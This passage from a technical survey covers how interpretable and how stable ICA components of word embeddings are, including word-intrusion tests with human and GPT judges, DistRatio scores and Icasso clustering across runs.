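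The published fastText vocabularies have two million entries per language. To build their tables, Yamagiwa and colleagues first took the words that appear in a set of bilingual dictionaries, because they needed translations to compare languages later. They then added the most frequent other words to bring the list to 50,000. Some stray forms remained, such as *car.* with a full stop, *car-* with a hyphen, and *2-dr*, which are all among the top words of the English car component.

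The GloVe analyses weighted all 400,000 words in the file equally, including web addresses and telephone numbers, so a few thousand rare names counted as much as a few thousand everyday words. This probably explains why one GloVe component consists of parts of Iranian village names, such as *qeshlaqi* and *kalayeh*.

### Extreme words, strong words and one-sided components

The top of a column is only one way to connect words with components. Musil and Mareček distinguish *extreme words* from *strong words*, using r(w)_c, the value of word w on component c. In the positive direction, the k extreme words of c are the k words with the highest r(w)_c, and in the negative direction they are the k words with the lowest. Each word is a strong word of the component on which |r(w)_c| is largest, in the positive or negative direction according to the sign of r(w)_c.

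Apart from ties, every word is a strong word of exactly one component in one direction, but it can be an extreme word of several components or of none. A component's extreme words and strong words can give different impressions of it. For example, one component in Musil and Mareček's news vectors represents people. The list of its extreme words begins with *motorcyclist*, *cyclist*, *hiker* and *firefighter*, while the list of its strong words begins with *man*, *woman*, *journalist* and *person*. Someone who saw only the extreme words might label the component "outdoor activities".

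Strong words also show whether a component has one meaningful end or two. On most components, nearly all words lie close to zero and a smaller group lies far out on one side. Musil and Mareček call a component one-sided if more than 70 percent of its strong words lie in the same direction. The other components have relatively few strong words, scattered over both sides. They suspect that the one-sided components are the interpretable ones and that the rest mostly contain noise, and they tested this with word intrusion.

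On average over several runs of ICA, about 361 components were one-sided and 161 were spread out. These counts add up to 522, but each run produced 512 components, so the averages should also add up to 512. The 161 may be a misprint for 151. Either way, about 70 percent of the components are one-sided.

The 70 percent threshold is less reliable for components with few strong words. If a component had ten strong words and each fell on either side at random, at least eight would land on the same side about 11 percent of the time. Some noise components could therefore pass as one-sided.

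Musil and Mareček also use a component's strong words to set its sign. They average the values of these words and flip the component if the average is negative. For a clearly one-sided component, this should give the same result as the skewness rule. If both ends are meaningful, both rules still make one end positive, and a reader who looks only at the top words will miss the other.

In vectors trained on English Wikipedia, Musil and Mareček found a component with *feminist*, *headmistress*, *abbess* and *nun* at one end and *Harold*, *Robert*, *Arthur* and *David* at the other. They describe it as an ordering by gender, but the ends are not exact opposites, since one consists mainly of nouns for women and the other mainly of men's first names.

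### Combining components

If components correspond to features, a word with two features should score high on two components. *Ferrari* scores high on [cars] and [italian], which Yamagiwa and colleagues write as *ferrari* = [cars] + [italian]. They also describe *kurosawa* as [film] + [japanese], *fellini* as [italian] + [film] and *sushi* as [japanese] + [dishes]. As one would expect, they found no word with large values on both [dishes] and [cars].

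The equation "*Ferrari* = [cars] + [italian]" leaves out 298 smaller terms, since every word vector is exactly the sum of its 300 components. The same is true of PCA components and the original coordinates, but ICA is distinctive here because a couple of the terms are large and people recognise them as the right ones. Another embedding may divide the word up differently. In the GloVe embedding, *ferrari* is among the top words of a component with the racing drivers *schumacher*, *barrichello* and *massa*, while a separate component has *sedan*, *v8* and *camry*.

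Yamagiwa and colleagues also chose the 30 words in their main illustration for their high values on two components. For each pairing of [dishes], [cars] or [film] with [italian] or [japanese], they took the 20 words with the largest sum of the two values. A large sum can come from one component alone, so they kept the five words whose second-highest value was largest. This is a sensible way to find words that combine two features, but it doesn't measure how many words in the vocabulary break down this clearly into components.

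Musil and Mareček multiply the two values instead. A word with the values 0.8 and 0 has a larger sum than a word with 0.35 and 0.35, but a smaller product (0 compared with about 0.12). Multiplication therefore works like an "and". Two strongly negative values also have a large positive product, but this rarely matters if the components are one-sided and oriented so that their large values are positive, since few words then have strongly negative values.

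The paper's best example comes from SGNS vectors trained on 78 million words of English fiction. One component, for sound, has *rumble*, *booming*, *roar* and *wail* at the top, and another, for animals, has *cats*, *predators*, *rats* and *lions*. The words with the highest product of their values on the two components are *growl*, *barking* and *purr*, followed by words such as *baying*, *bleating* and *chirping*. Of the 15 words listed for the product, only *howl* is among the top 15 for sound and none is among the top 15 for animals, so the other 14 appear in neither list. The product of sound and horses gives *hooves* and *whinny*, and the product of sound and door gives *click*, *clang* and *creak*.

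These results show that words with both features have high values on both axes, even when they are not at the top of either. The product finds words associated with both topics regardless of how the topics are related, so it does not compute the meaning of a phrase. The list for sound and animals contains *crickets*, which are animals and not sounds, and the list for clothing and army contains *Infantry* as well as *uniforms*. Musil and Mareček picked these pairs by hand and did not compare the method with simpler ones. A simpler method, finding the words nearest to the sum of the ordinary vectors for *sound* and *animal*, might also turn up *growl*.

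In their 2024 study, Yamagiwa and colleagues built an artificial vector with equal values on two or three components and zero everywhere else, then looked for the words with the highest cosine to it. With two components, this cosine is the sum of the word's two scaled values, divided by √2. Combining [food] and [animals] gave *chicken*, *meat* and *fish*, while [food] and [plants] gave *vegetables*, *tomato* and *potatoes*. With all three components, the results included *mushrooms*, *fruits* and *figs*, which the researchers explain as plant foods that animals like. That interpretation seems too strong, because a word can reach a high sum with high values on only two of the three components, and the cosines fell as the number of components grew.

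They also removed a component from the embedding of *woman*. The word has a large value on a component they labelled [female], whose top words are *her*, *wife*, *mother*, *daughter* and *actress*. The nearest words to *woman* were originally *girl* (0.691), *man* (0.679) and *mother* (0.632). After they set the [female] value of *woman* to zero, *man* became the nearest word at 0.720, and *mother* fell to 0.467. The score of *man* rose because *man* has a negative value on [female], which had lowered its similarity to *woman*.

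This is better evidence for the label than a list of top words, because it tests what the component contributes to a word's position. But *girl* was still second at 0.595, *female* was fourth, and *women* remained in the top ten. If the component contained everything the embedding encodes about gender, these words should have fallen further relative to *boy* and *men*.

### Splitting a cosine into components

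The result for *woman* and *man* follows from a general formula. Let ŝ and t̂ be the vectors of two words after ICA, scaled to length 1. Their cosine is their inner product,

cos = ŝ₁t̂₁ + ŝ₂t̂₂ + … + ŝ₃₀₀t̂₃₀₀,

so each component adds one product to the similarity of the two words. A product is large and positive when both words score high on the component, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Yamagiwa and colleagues call each product the semantic similarity of the two words on that axis.

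The main example is *ultraviolet* and *light*, which have a cosine similarity of 0.485 in the whitened GloVe vectors. The table shows the four largest products. The two values of 0.06 are rounded and were calculated from the other numbers.

| Component | *ultraviolet* | *light* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| [spectrum] | 0.535 | 0.554 | 0.296 |
| [chemistry] | 0.265 | 0.114 | 0.030 |
| [function words] | 0.06 | 0.379 | 0.022 |
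| [boxing] | 0.06 | 0.230 | 0.014 |
| Other 296 components together | | | 0.123 |
| Total (the cosine) | | | 0.485 |

[spectrum] accounts for 61 percent of the similarity. The table also shows separate uses of *light*. Its value on [boxing], where *welterweight* and *heavyweight* are the top words, presumably comes from weight classes such as light heavyweight. *Ultraviolet* scores close to zero there, so this use of *light* adds almost nothing to the cosine. PCA gives the same total, but its largest product is 0.024, and the similarity is spread over many components that nobody can name.

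The example is about as favourable as possible, since *light* and *ultraviolet* rank first and second on [spectrum]. To test the idea more generally, Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only the p largest products for each pair of words and set the rest to zero. They measured the average correlation with human similarity ratings on eight datasets, and the average accuracy on 30 types of analogy, counting an answer as correct only if the right word ranked first.

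| Products kept | Similarity, ICA | Similarity, PCA | Analogies, ICA | Analogies, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Ten ICA products preserve most of the agreement with human ratings, but less than half of the accuracy on analogies. A few components are therefore enough to estimate roughly how related two words are, while finer distinctions depend on dozens. The ten also differ from pair to pair, so the whole set of components is still needed. With 50 products, PCA performs nearly as well as ICA.

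Yamagiwa and colleagues propose a significance test to decide which of a word's component values are large enough to mention. If a component pointed in a random direction, a word's scaled value on it would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058. The value of *ultraviolet* on [spectrum] is more than nine times that. Since there are 300 components, they multiply each p-value by 300 and keep the components for which the result is below 0.05. For *ultraviolet* these are [spectrum], [chemistry] and [space], and for *light* they are [spectrum], [function words] and [boxing].

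For the pair, [spectrum] and [chemistry] pass a similar test for products, with a standard deviation of 1/300. [chemistry] therefore counts as shared by the two words even though it did not pass the test for *light*, a slight inconsistency acknowledged in the study.

The study's p-values also assume that the axes are almost random directions, but ICA chooses axes along which the words' values are unusually non-Gaussian. Although a bell curve fits the overall histogram of values well, the p-value for *ultraviolet* on [spectrum], about 10⁻²⁰, comes from the far tail, where a heavy-tailed component differs most from a bell curve. The test is useful for picking out large values, but its p-values should not be taken literally.

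The products in the formula add up to the cosine similarity of the centred and whitened vectors, which differs from the cosine similarity of the original GloVe vectors.

### Putting related components side by side

Three hundred labelled components are tedious to read in arbitrary order, so *Axis Tour* places similar ones next to each other. It represents each component by the average of the scaled vectors of its top 100 words, then looks for the circular order of all 300 averages that gives the highest total cosine between neighbours. This is the travelling salesman problem, with components as cities and one minus the cosine as the distance between them. A standard solver finds a good route in about a second. The method then cuts the circle between the two least similar neighbours.

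In parts of the resulting list, each entry is loosely related to the one before it. One stretch runs from colours to light, space, aircraft, ships, storms, weather, habitats and plants. Another runs from Serbia through Russia, the Czech Republic and Germany to France, then to Canada, Australia, English towns and football leagues.

The average cosine between neighbouring components in the tour is 0.244, compared with 0.017 when they are ordered by skewness. This mostly confirms that the solver worked, since the method maximises this quantity. In a more independent test, four GPT models were given the ten top words for each component and were asked whether the next component in the tour or the next by skewness was more closely related to it. All four chose the tour more often, GPT-3.5 Turbo by the smallest margin. But sorting by skewness ignores meaning, so it is a weak baseline.

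The order of the components depends on how many top words are averaged for each one. With only one word per component, the component for women was placed between those for awards and films, because its top word is *actress*. *Axis Tour* tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 words, and the order from 100 words held up best when the similarity of neighbouring components was measured with the other settings.

The order can also help shorten vectors. *Axis Tour* divides the list into equal stretches and merges each stretch into one coordinate, giving more weight to components with higher skewness. With 20 coordinates, the average correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.42, compared with 0.23 for the first 20 principal components and 0.20 for the 20 most skewed ICA components. PCA scored slightly higher on analogies, at 0.09 against 0.07. With 100 coordinates, the differences were small.

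The comparison with the skewed components does not isolate the effect of the order, because Axis Tour merges all 300 components, whereas the other method keeps only 20. A fairer control would merge the components in random order.

Components with high skewness tend to have more similar neighbours in the tour (rank correlation 0.43). The unreadable components have no natural neighbours, and some of them end up together. Most components from 178 to 204 have no recognisable theme in their top five words. A single line also cannot keep all related components close together. *Liga* and *relegated* are among the top words of component 31, but the football players, with *striker* and *midfielder*, do not appear until component 45.

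## How interpretable the components are

A few examples can't show how many components are readable. People are good at finding patterns, and a researcher who prints five components out of 300 will naturally choose clear ones, such as one whose word list begins with *dishes*, *meat* and *noodles*. Two groups started from the same test to find out how many are readable. Musil and Mareček asked people and language models to judge all the components, and Yamagiwa and colleagues computed a score from distances between words.

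### Finding the odd word out

The word intrusion test adds one unrelated word to the top words of a component and asks a judge to find it. In an example from Yamagiwa and colleagues, the top words are *windows*, *microsoft*, *linux*, *unix* and *os*, and the intruder is *hamster*. If the top words had nothing in common, the judge could only guess. Chang and colleagues devised the test in 2009 for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) points out that the test measures behaviour, since judges do not have to name the theme or rate its quality. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls it the de facto test of interpretability.

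Musil and Mareček applied the test to their 512-dimensional word2vec vectors. Each of the 512 components has two ends, so they tested 1,024 directions. For each direction, they took the four most extreme words and added an intruder, drawn at random from the top 10 percent of words in another random component and direction. They did the same with the 512 raw coordinates. Three people answered the questions independently, and later GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered similar ones.

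| Judge | Raw coordinates | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people (average) | 317 (31%) | not tested | 426 (42%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 (28%) | 274 (27%) | 467 (46%) |
| GPT-4 | 273 (27%) | not tested | 524 (51%) |

A person guessing at random would find about 205 intruders, or 20 percent. The raw coordinates therefore have some meaning, but the score with ICA is about twice as far above chance.

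The two sets of vectors differ more sharply in the agreement between the three people. All three picked the correct intruder in 190 ICA directions but only 90 raw ones. They agreed on the same wrong word in 82 ICA directions and 120 raw ones, so when they agreed on a raw direction, they were wrong more often than right. This can happen when three of the four top words belong together by chance and the fourth does not. The paper gives 8 as the chance level for both kinds of agreement, but that is correct only for agreement on the intruder. There are four wrong words to agree on, so three people guessing at random would agree on one of them about 33 times.

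For the language models, Musil and Mareček instead drew the four words at random from the 20 most extreme ones, which let them build five different test sets for GPT-3.5. The standard deviation across these sets was about 6 for the ICA score and about 12 for the PCA and raw-coordinate scores. ICA's lead is many times larger than this variation, but the gap between PCA and the raw coordinates is not much larger than it. The GPT-4 test was more limited, and its scores have no standard deviation.

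GPT-3.5 also tended to choose words at certain positions in the list, whatever the words were. Musil and Mareček therefore asked each question five times, moving the words so that the intruder occupied every position once, and counted the intruder as found if at least three answers were right. This reduces the effect of position bias but also changes the chance level. A model that guessed afresh each time would pass only 5.8 percent of the questions, or about 59 of 1,024, and one that always chose the same position would pass none. Only a model that chose the same arbitrary word in every rotation would reach 20 percent. The 20 percent baseline therefore fits the human test, but the models' scores may be further above chance than that baseline suggests.

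### Why half the directions should fail

Most components are one-sided, which limits how high the score can be. If a component has car words at one end and unrelated words at the other, a judge can't work out the answer to one of its two questions. Musil and Mareček conclude that the best possible score is around 50 percent, so a score of 42 percent is better than it sounds. Since human scores can only range from about 20 to 50 percent, a difference of 11 points is large.

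That ceiling is slightly too low, because judges will sometimes guess right at the meaningless end. If all 512 components had exactly one meaningful end and judges always found the intruder there, they would also guess right at about a fifth of the other 512 ends, for a total of about 614, or 60 percent. GPT-4's score of 524 is already above 512.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many directions are readable. Suppose that people always find the intruder in m readable directions and guess in the rest. The expected score is then

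m + (1,024 − m)/5.

Setting this equal to 426 gives m ≈ 276 for ICA, and setting it equal to 317 gives m ≈ 141 for the raw coordinates. If each of the 276 directions belongs to a different component, about 54 percent of the ICA components have a readable end. The true figure is probably higher, because people sometimes miss the intruder even when the other words belong together.

Further evidence suggests that directions with more strong words are easier to interpret. The number of intruders GPT-3.5 found in a direction correlated at 0.65 with the share of the vocabulary that were strong words of that direction.

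### From "only some" to "most"

The first version of the paper, Musil and Mareček's *Independent Components of Word Embeddings Represent Semantic Features* (2022), states that "only some" of the components represent semantic features, while the 2024 version states that most do. The numbers do not support the obvious explanation that better tests found more interpretable components.

In 2022, the main evidence came from one hired annotator, who saw the top 50 words in each direction together with its strong words and tried to name what they had in common. The annotator found a meaning at one end of 378 components, at both ends of 15, and at neither end of 119, so 393 of the 512 components (77 percent) were interpretable. The intrusion test was still preliminary, with a single person having found 475 intruders for ICA and 369 for the raw coordinates.

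The 2024 version relies instead on the intrusion test, using three people's answers for both sets of vectors, the model judges and the comparison with PCA. The human scores fell from 475 to an average of 426 for ICA and from 369 to 317 for the raw coordinates, so ICA's advantage stayed almost the same. All three people found the intruder in 190 ICA directions, down from 211. The later evidence is better because it comes from more judges and a fairer comparison, but the change from "some" to "most" is mainly a change of wording.

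The labels can be checked against the intrusion scores. The annotator accepted 378 + 2·15 = 408 directions. If judges found every intruder in those directions and guessed in the others, they would score about 531. GPT-4 came close to that score, but people fell about 100 short. One reason may be that the annotator saw far more words than the four in an intrusion question, and a theme can be clear from 50 words but not from the first four.

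Musil and Mareček think the annotator sometimes found a meaning in a random selection of words. The annotator also missed a real pattern in one component, which contained words from a particular author's blog posts. Nobody could have recognised this pattern without searching the training corpus. Still, the labels agreed well with one-sidedness. The annotator left most components below the 70 percent threshold unlabelled, and the meaningful end of a one-sided component was always the one with more strong words.

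### Measuring intrusion by distance

Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced the judge with a calculation. Their score, DistRatio, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2016, compares how far the intruder is from the top words with how far the top words are from each other. For an axis a with k top words, it uses two averages:

- IntraDist(a) is the average distance between two of the top words.
- InterDist(a) is the average distance from the intruder to a top word.

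DistRatio is InterDist(a)/IntraDist(a), averaged over all axes. It is 1 if the intruder is as far from the top words as they are from each other, and it increases as the top words get closer together. Yamagiwa and colleagues used the top five words on each axis. They chose each intruder at random from words that rank in the lower half of the tested axis but in the top 10 percent of some other axis. They averaged the results over ten runs with different intruders.

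They compared PCA and ICA with two other ways of whitening their English SGNS vectors. ZCA rescales the vectors along the principal directions and then rotates them back, so the new coordinates stay as close as possible to the original ones. Varimax is a rotation from factor analysis that is meant to give each word large values on only a few axes.

| Method | DistRatio | Average cosine between top words that would produce it |
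|---|---|---|
| ICA | 1.57 | 0.59 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 0.37 |
| PCA | 1.13 | 0.22 |
| ZCA | 1.04 | 0.08 |

The last column is only an illustration. It assumes that all vectors have length 1 and that the intruder is at right angles to the top words, and therefore √2 away from them. A ratio of 1.57 then means the top words are about 0.90 apart, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.59.

The four methods differ only by a rotation, which leaves distances unchanged, so their DistRatio scores differ only because their axes rank different words highest. The top five words on a typical ICA axis are close neighbours, while those on a typical PCA axis are spread across the space.

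Varimax comes second because, on whitened vectors, it maximises the total kurtosis of the components. It belongs to a family of methods that minimise a weighted sum of two quantities. Let yᵢⱼ be the value of word i on component j. The first quantity multiplies the squares of two different values of the same word and adds up all such products, so it is large when words have several large values. The second does the same for pairs of words on the same component. For whitened vectors, rotation changes neither the length of a word's vector nor the variance of a component, so each quantity equals a constant minus Q, the sum of all the fourth powers yᵢⱼ⁴. Whatever the weights, the method therefore maximises Q, which is equivalent to maximising total kurtosis.

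On whitened vectors, varimax is a form of ICA that uses kurtosis instead of FastICA's log cosh. Yamagiwa and colleagues tried four members of the family, and all scored 1.26. Kurtosis is more sensitive than log cosh to words with extreme values, which may be why varimax finds less coherent axes than FastICA.

Later studies used similar scores. Yamagiwa and colleagues again found ICA axes more interpretable than PCA axes, this time in GloVe vectors, and dividing each vector by its length made the ICA axes even more interpretable. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* computed an intrusion score for each of 300 components and kept the best 150 for a map of related meanings.

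DistRatio is easy to compute and repeatable, but it involves no human judgement. It uses the embedding's own distances to measure how well the top words belong together, so any tight cluster scores well. The GloVe component with parts of Iranian village names would probably score very well, though few readers would learn anything from its top words. A loose but meaningful group of words could score badly.

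*Topics in the Haystack* (2023) compared several automatic intruder measures with the human answers that Chang and colleagues had collected for topic models. One measure reached a correlation of 0.73 with those answers, not far below the 0.77 between people. Another, the average cosine between the intruder and the topic words, was the best at finding the true intruder but much worse at predicting which word people would choose. This measure, the closest to DistRatio, found intruders that people overlooked, which is a drawback when the goal is to measure what people can interpret.

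*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that automatic scores can mislead. Five philosophy students judged the topics that six topic models produced from articles in philosophy of science journals. Top2Vec had the highest automatic coherence, a score based on how often the top words occur together, but the students identified the smallest share of intruders in its topics (69 percent). BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest human score (90 percent). This result does not show that the ICA score is wrong, because coherence is a different measure from DistRatio and topics are not components. The case for ICA is convincing because the human test and DistRatio both support it, on different embeddings.

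### How few components a word needs

Intrusion tests examine one component at a time. Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested how much of each word's meaning is held in its largest components. For each word, they kept the k components with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero. They then repeated the 14 analogy tasks and six similarity tasks for several values of k. The four methods score the same with all 300 components, but with fewer, the scores depend on how well each method concentrates the information in each word's largest components.

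For the analogy *athens* is to *greece* as *rome* is to *italy*, the program computes *greece* − *athens* + *rome* and checks whether *italy* is among the ten nearest words. With k = 1, each word has a value only on the axis of its largest component. If *athens* and *greece* share a Greek axis, their values largely cancel, leaving the value of *rome* on an Italian axis. The analogy can succeed if *italy* is on that axis too. But every other word on the axis has the same cosine, so the result also depends on how the program orders ties.

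The table gives the accuracy for analogies and the rank correlation with human ratings for WS353 and SimLex-999, two sets of word pairs.

| Task | ICA, k = 1 | PCA, k = 1 | Varimax, k = 1 | ICA, k = 10 | PCA, k = 10 | Varimax, k = 10 | All, k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Nationality adjectives | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
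| Plural nouns | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Currencies | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Adjective to adverb | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Average of 14 analogy tasks | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| WS353 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
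| Average of six similarity tasks | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

ICA works best on capitals. Keeping ten ICA components per word gives almost the same accuracy as keeping all of them, while keeping ten PCA components gives little more than a third of it. Countries have their own axes, and a capital and its country score high on the same one.

Ten ICA components do worse on grammar and finer differences in meaning. They score 0.17 out of a possible 0.40 on the past tense task and 0.01 out of 0.14 on opposites. The similarity sets show the same contrast. On SimLex-999, where people rated genuine similarity, ten ICA components reach barely half the full correlation and do little better than ten PCA components. As in the GloVe experiment with the largest products, a few components capture a word's topic but not the finer distinctions.

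ICA does not score highest on every task. On the currency task, varimax scores higher than ICA with one component and slightly higher with ten. Both methods do better with ten components than with the full vector, so the small components must add more noise than information on this task. With 100 components, the methods score similarly, and ICA is slightly lower on a few tasks. It scores 0.66 on matching cities to American states, against 0.67 for PCA, and 0.23 on SimLex-999, against 0.25 for both PCA and ZCA.

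ICA's lead is also smaller when the vectors are rotated without being rescaled first. With ten components, ICA then averages 0.41 on analogies, and the best competing rotation reaches 0.29. With a single component, varimax scores higher than ICA on WS353, at 0.40 to 0.32.

The set-up favours ICA in one respect, because Yamagiwa and colleagues chose how to weight words by frequency after seeing how the ICA vectors performed on these same tasks. That could explain small differences, but hardly a gap as large as 0.90 against 0.37.

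The test also measures concentration, not interpretability. An axis could carry a large part of many words' vectors without anyone being able to name it. But the test has an advantage over intrusion because it includes words that never come near the top of any component.

### Shortcuts for the judge

A judge can find an intruder without understanding the component, so a correct answer shows that the top words share something, but not that the component's label is right. For example, one component that Musil and Mareček found contains surnames of famous people called David. If the intruder is an ordinary noun, a judge can pick it out by its lowercase first letter without knowing that these people are all called David.

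Word frequency is another possible shortcut, because a common word stands out among four rare ones. Prouteau and colleagues therefore chose intruders about as frequent as the top words. They also required the intruder to rank in the lower half of the tested topic, as Yamagiwa and colleagues did. Musil and Mareček drew theirs at random from the top of another component, so some intruders may also have scored high on the tested one. If the two components are independent, about one intruder in ten would fall in the top tenth of the tested component.

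Prouteau and colleagues found that judges also did slightly worse when the intruder was more similar to the top words (a correlation of −0.145). Correcting for this changed some scores but not the ranking of the six topic models.

Researchers have recently used the test on the features of neural networks and met new forms of the same problems. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested features of a protein model by showing a language model short stretches of protein, with marks where a feature was active. The number and position of the marks could have revealed the intruder, so the study copied a pattern of marks from a genuine example onto it. Even so, the tested feature was active somewhere in the intruder in 5.8 percent of trials. For one feature this happened in 22 of 24 trials, and leaving those out changed whether the feature was judged interpretable.

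Forced choices are also a problem because a judge who sees no pattern must still name a word. In *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding*, people could instead mark each word with a plus, a minus or a sign for uncertainty. These marks help separate confident answers from lucky guesses, which cannot be done with Musil and Mareček's counts.

### Can a language model replace people?

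Automatic evaluation predates large language models. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) describes a 2014 system that learned to pick out the intruder from statistics on how strongly words are associated. Using a language model as the judge is now routine. *S2WTM* (2025), for instance, used GPT-4 to test topics from several models, with three series of questions for each topic.

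Musil and Mareček recommend the method as a cheap substitute for human judges but say that researchers still have to establish which prompts and models make it reliable. Their own results give some reason for caution, since moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised the ICA score by 57 but did not raise the score of the raw coordinates. The larger model presumably knew more of the names and facts that link the top words. Such knowledge helps a judge find patterns that really are in the vectors, but a component that only a very well-informed judge can interpret is less useful to an ordinary reader.

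Paulo and Belrose (2025) made the most careful comparison of people and models in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a language model's internal vectors from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Each question showed four short texts that activated a feature and one that did not. On 56 features, the human scores and those of Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.85. People mostly scored higher than the model, which suggests it was not relying on patterns too obscure for them. But the people were the two researchers, who knew the material well. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, also agreed with them less (0.64, on a slightly different measure of correlation). In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) had people label the ICA components of language models directly.

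### Below the top words

The most serious limitation of the tests on word vectors is that they cover only the highest-ranked words for each component. Yamagiwa and colleagues used the top five words per axis, and Musil and Mareček used none ranked below twentieth. A component's top five words could fit together perfectly even if the rest were in no recognisable order.

Paulo and Belrose designed their test to include weaker activations. They divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups, from weakest to strongest, and took all four genuine examples in a question from the same group. People found 78 percent of the intruders when the examples came from the strongest groups, but 65 percent over all groups. The models also did worst on the weakest examples, but still clearly beat the 20 percent expected by chance. Tests that use only the strongest activations therefore overstate how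 interpretable a feature is as a whole, at least for sparse autoencoders.

In a second experiment, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a group with a different activation strength. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weak example among four of the strongest 51 percent of the time, but one of the strongest among four weak ones only about 13 percent of the time, which is below the 20 percent expected by chance. If a feature only meant "cars" or "not cars", the strength of the activation would make no difference and the model could only guess. Weak and strong activations of the same feature evidently differ in content, but not in the regular way one would expect if the value measured how much of a quality is present.

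The same experiment would be easy to run on word vectors by drawing four words from the same tenth of a component's positive values. Most words have small values on most components, so the lower tenths contain a large part of the vocabulary. If *toyota* and *garage* both have positive values on [cars], we cannot tell from the top of the list whether the lower value of *garage* means "somewhat about cars" or comes from something else.

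## Whether the same components return in other runs, languages and models

A component that reflects a real feature of the word vectors should reappear when someone repeats the analysis. PCA gives the same components every time, apart from their signs, but FastICA starts from random values, so two runs on the same vectors can differ. A researcher who has labelled the components of one run can't tell from that run alone which of them would appear in another.

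Himberg and Hyvärinen explain in *ICASSO* why the results vary. Real data never follow the mixing model exactly, so the measure of non-Gaussianity may have many peaks of about the same height, and the starting point determines which ones the algorithm reaches. For instance, one run might find an axis for cars, and another might find an axis for cars and motorcycles that is almost as non-Gaussian. A limited sample also adds statistical error, however well the algorithm works.

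### Clustering the components of many runs

Himberg and Hyvärinen's software, Icasso, runs ICA many times and looks for components that recur. Ten runs on 300-dimensional vectors give 3,000 components to compare. According to stabilized-ica's *Icasso algorithm*, the runs start from different random vectors and can use different random samples of the data. The program measures the similarity of two components as the absolute value of their correlation across all words, because the sign of a component is arbitrary.

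At first, each of the 3,000 components forms its own cluster. The program merges the two clusters whose members are most similar on average, and repeats this until 300 clusters remain. If ICA returned the same components every time, each cluster would contain the same component from each of the ten runs.

Each cluster then gets a quality index:

quality index = (average similarity within the cluster) − (average similarity between its members and all other components).

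A component that returned exactly in all ten runs would score 1. Its copies would correlate perfectly with each other and not at all with other components, because the components of a run are uncorrelated. If the ten versions correlated at 0.8 with each other, the cluster would score about 0.8.

A cluster with a single member would score at least 0.94 on the index, because the average within a cluster includes each component's correlation of 1 with itself. A high score is therefore convincing only if the cluster contains components from most of the runs.

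### How many components return

In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) applied Icasso to the 157-language fastText vectors for English, Japanese and Chinese. They took 50,000 words per language, ran ICA ten times on each language's vectors and grouped the resulting components into 300 clusters. In English, 118 clusters scored above 0.8, compared with 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. Scores fell sharply below 0.8, so it is a reasonable cutoff.

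By this measure, 39 percent of the English components are stable, 35 percent of the Chinese and 21 percent of the Japanese. These shares may be too high, since Li and colleagues do not give the cluster sizes. Components from brain scans, for which Icasso became a standard tool, are much more stable. *Functional Network Overlap as Revealed by fMRI Using sICA* analyzed four sets of scans. Most components scored above 0.8, and only one to six per set scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

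The unstable components may still be meaningful. Some may blend nearly Gaussian directions, which ICA can't tell apart and may mix differently in each run. The stable components fix the space that remains for the others, so the unstable components span the same space in every run even though they change individually. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders, where unstable features rarely reappear after retraining but the space they span does.

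A component can also be interpretable without being stable. Musil and Mareček's annotator found a meaning in 77 percent of the components of one embedding, about twice the share that returned reliably in English fastText. These percentages come from different embeddings, so they are not strictly comparable. But a clear list of top words from a single run is weak evidence that another run would produce the same list.

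Li and colleagues suggest that English has the largest number of stable clusters because it is the source language of the bilingual dictionaries they used. They attribute Chinese having more than Japanese to the fact that a Chinese word in these dictionaries corresponds to more English words than a Japanese word does, perhaps because Chinese words have more meanings. The June 2024 preprint has the same figures as the version published that November, but also mentions a larger sample size as a reason for the Chinese result.

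Neither explanation is persuasive. Grave and colleagues trained the vectors for each language separately, and Li and colleagues ran ICA on each language separately. The dictionaries only determined which 6,903 of the 50,000 words went into the tables first. Non-Gaussianity does not explain the order either. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured a much lower median kurtosis for Chinese than for Japanese on the same public vectors, which should make the Chinese axes harder to find.

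All ten runs used the same word vectors, so the quality index measures only how much ICA's results vary between runs. Testing the effect of randomness in embedding training would require training several embeddings on the same text and running ICA on each.

### Stopping too early

Some of the variation between runs may come from stopping FastICA before it has finished. Yamagiwa and colleagues also tried two limits between the 100 and 10,000 rounds mentioned earlier, and DistRatio rose each time they raised the limit.

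| Maximum rounds | DistRatio |
|---|---|
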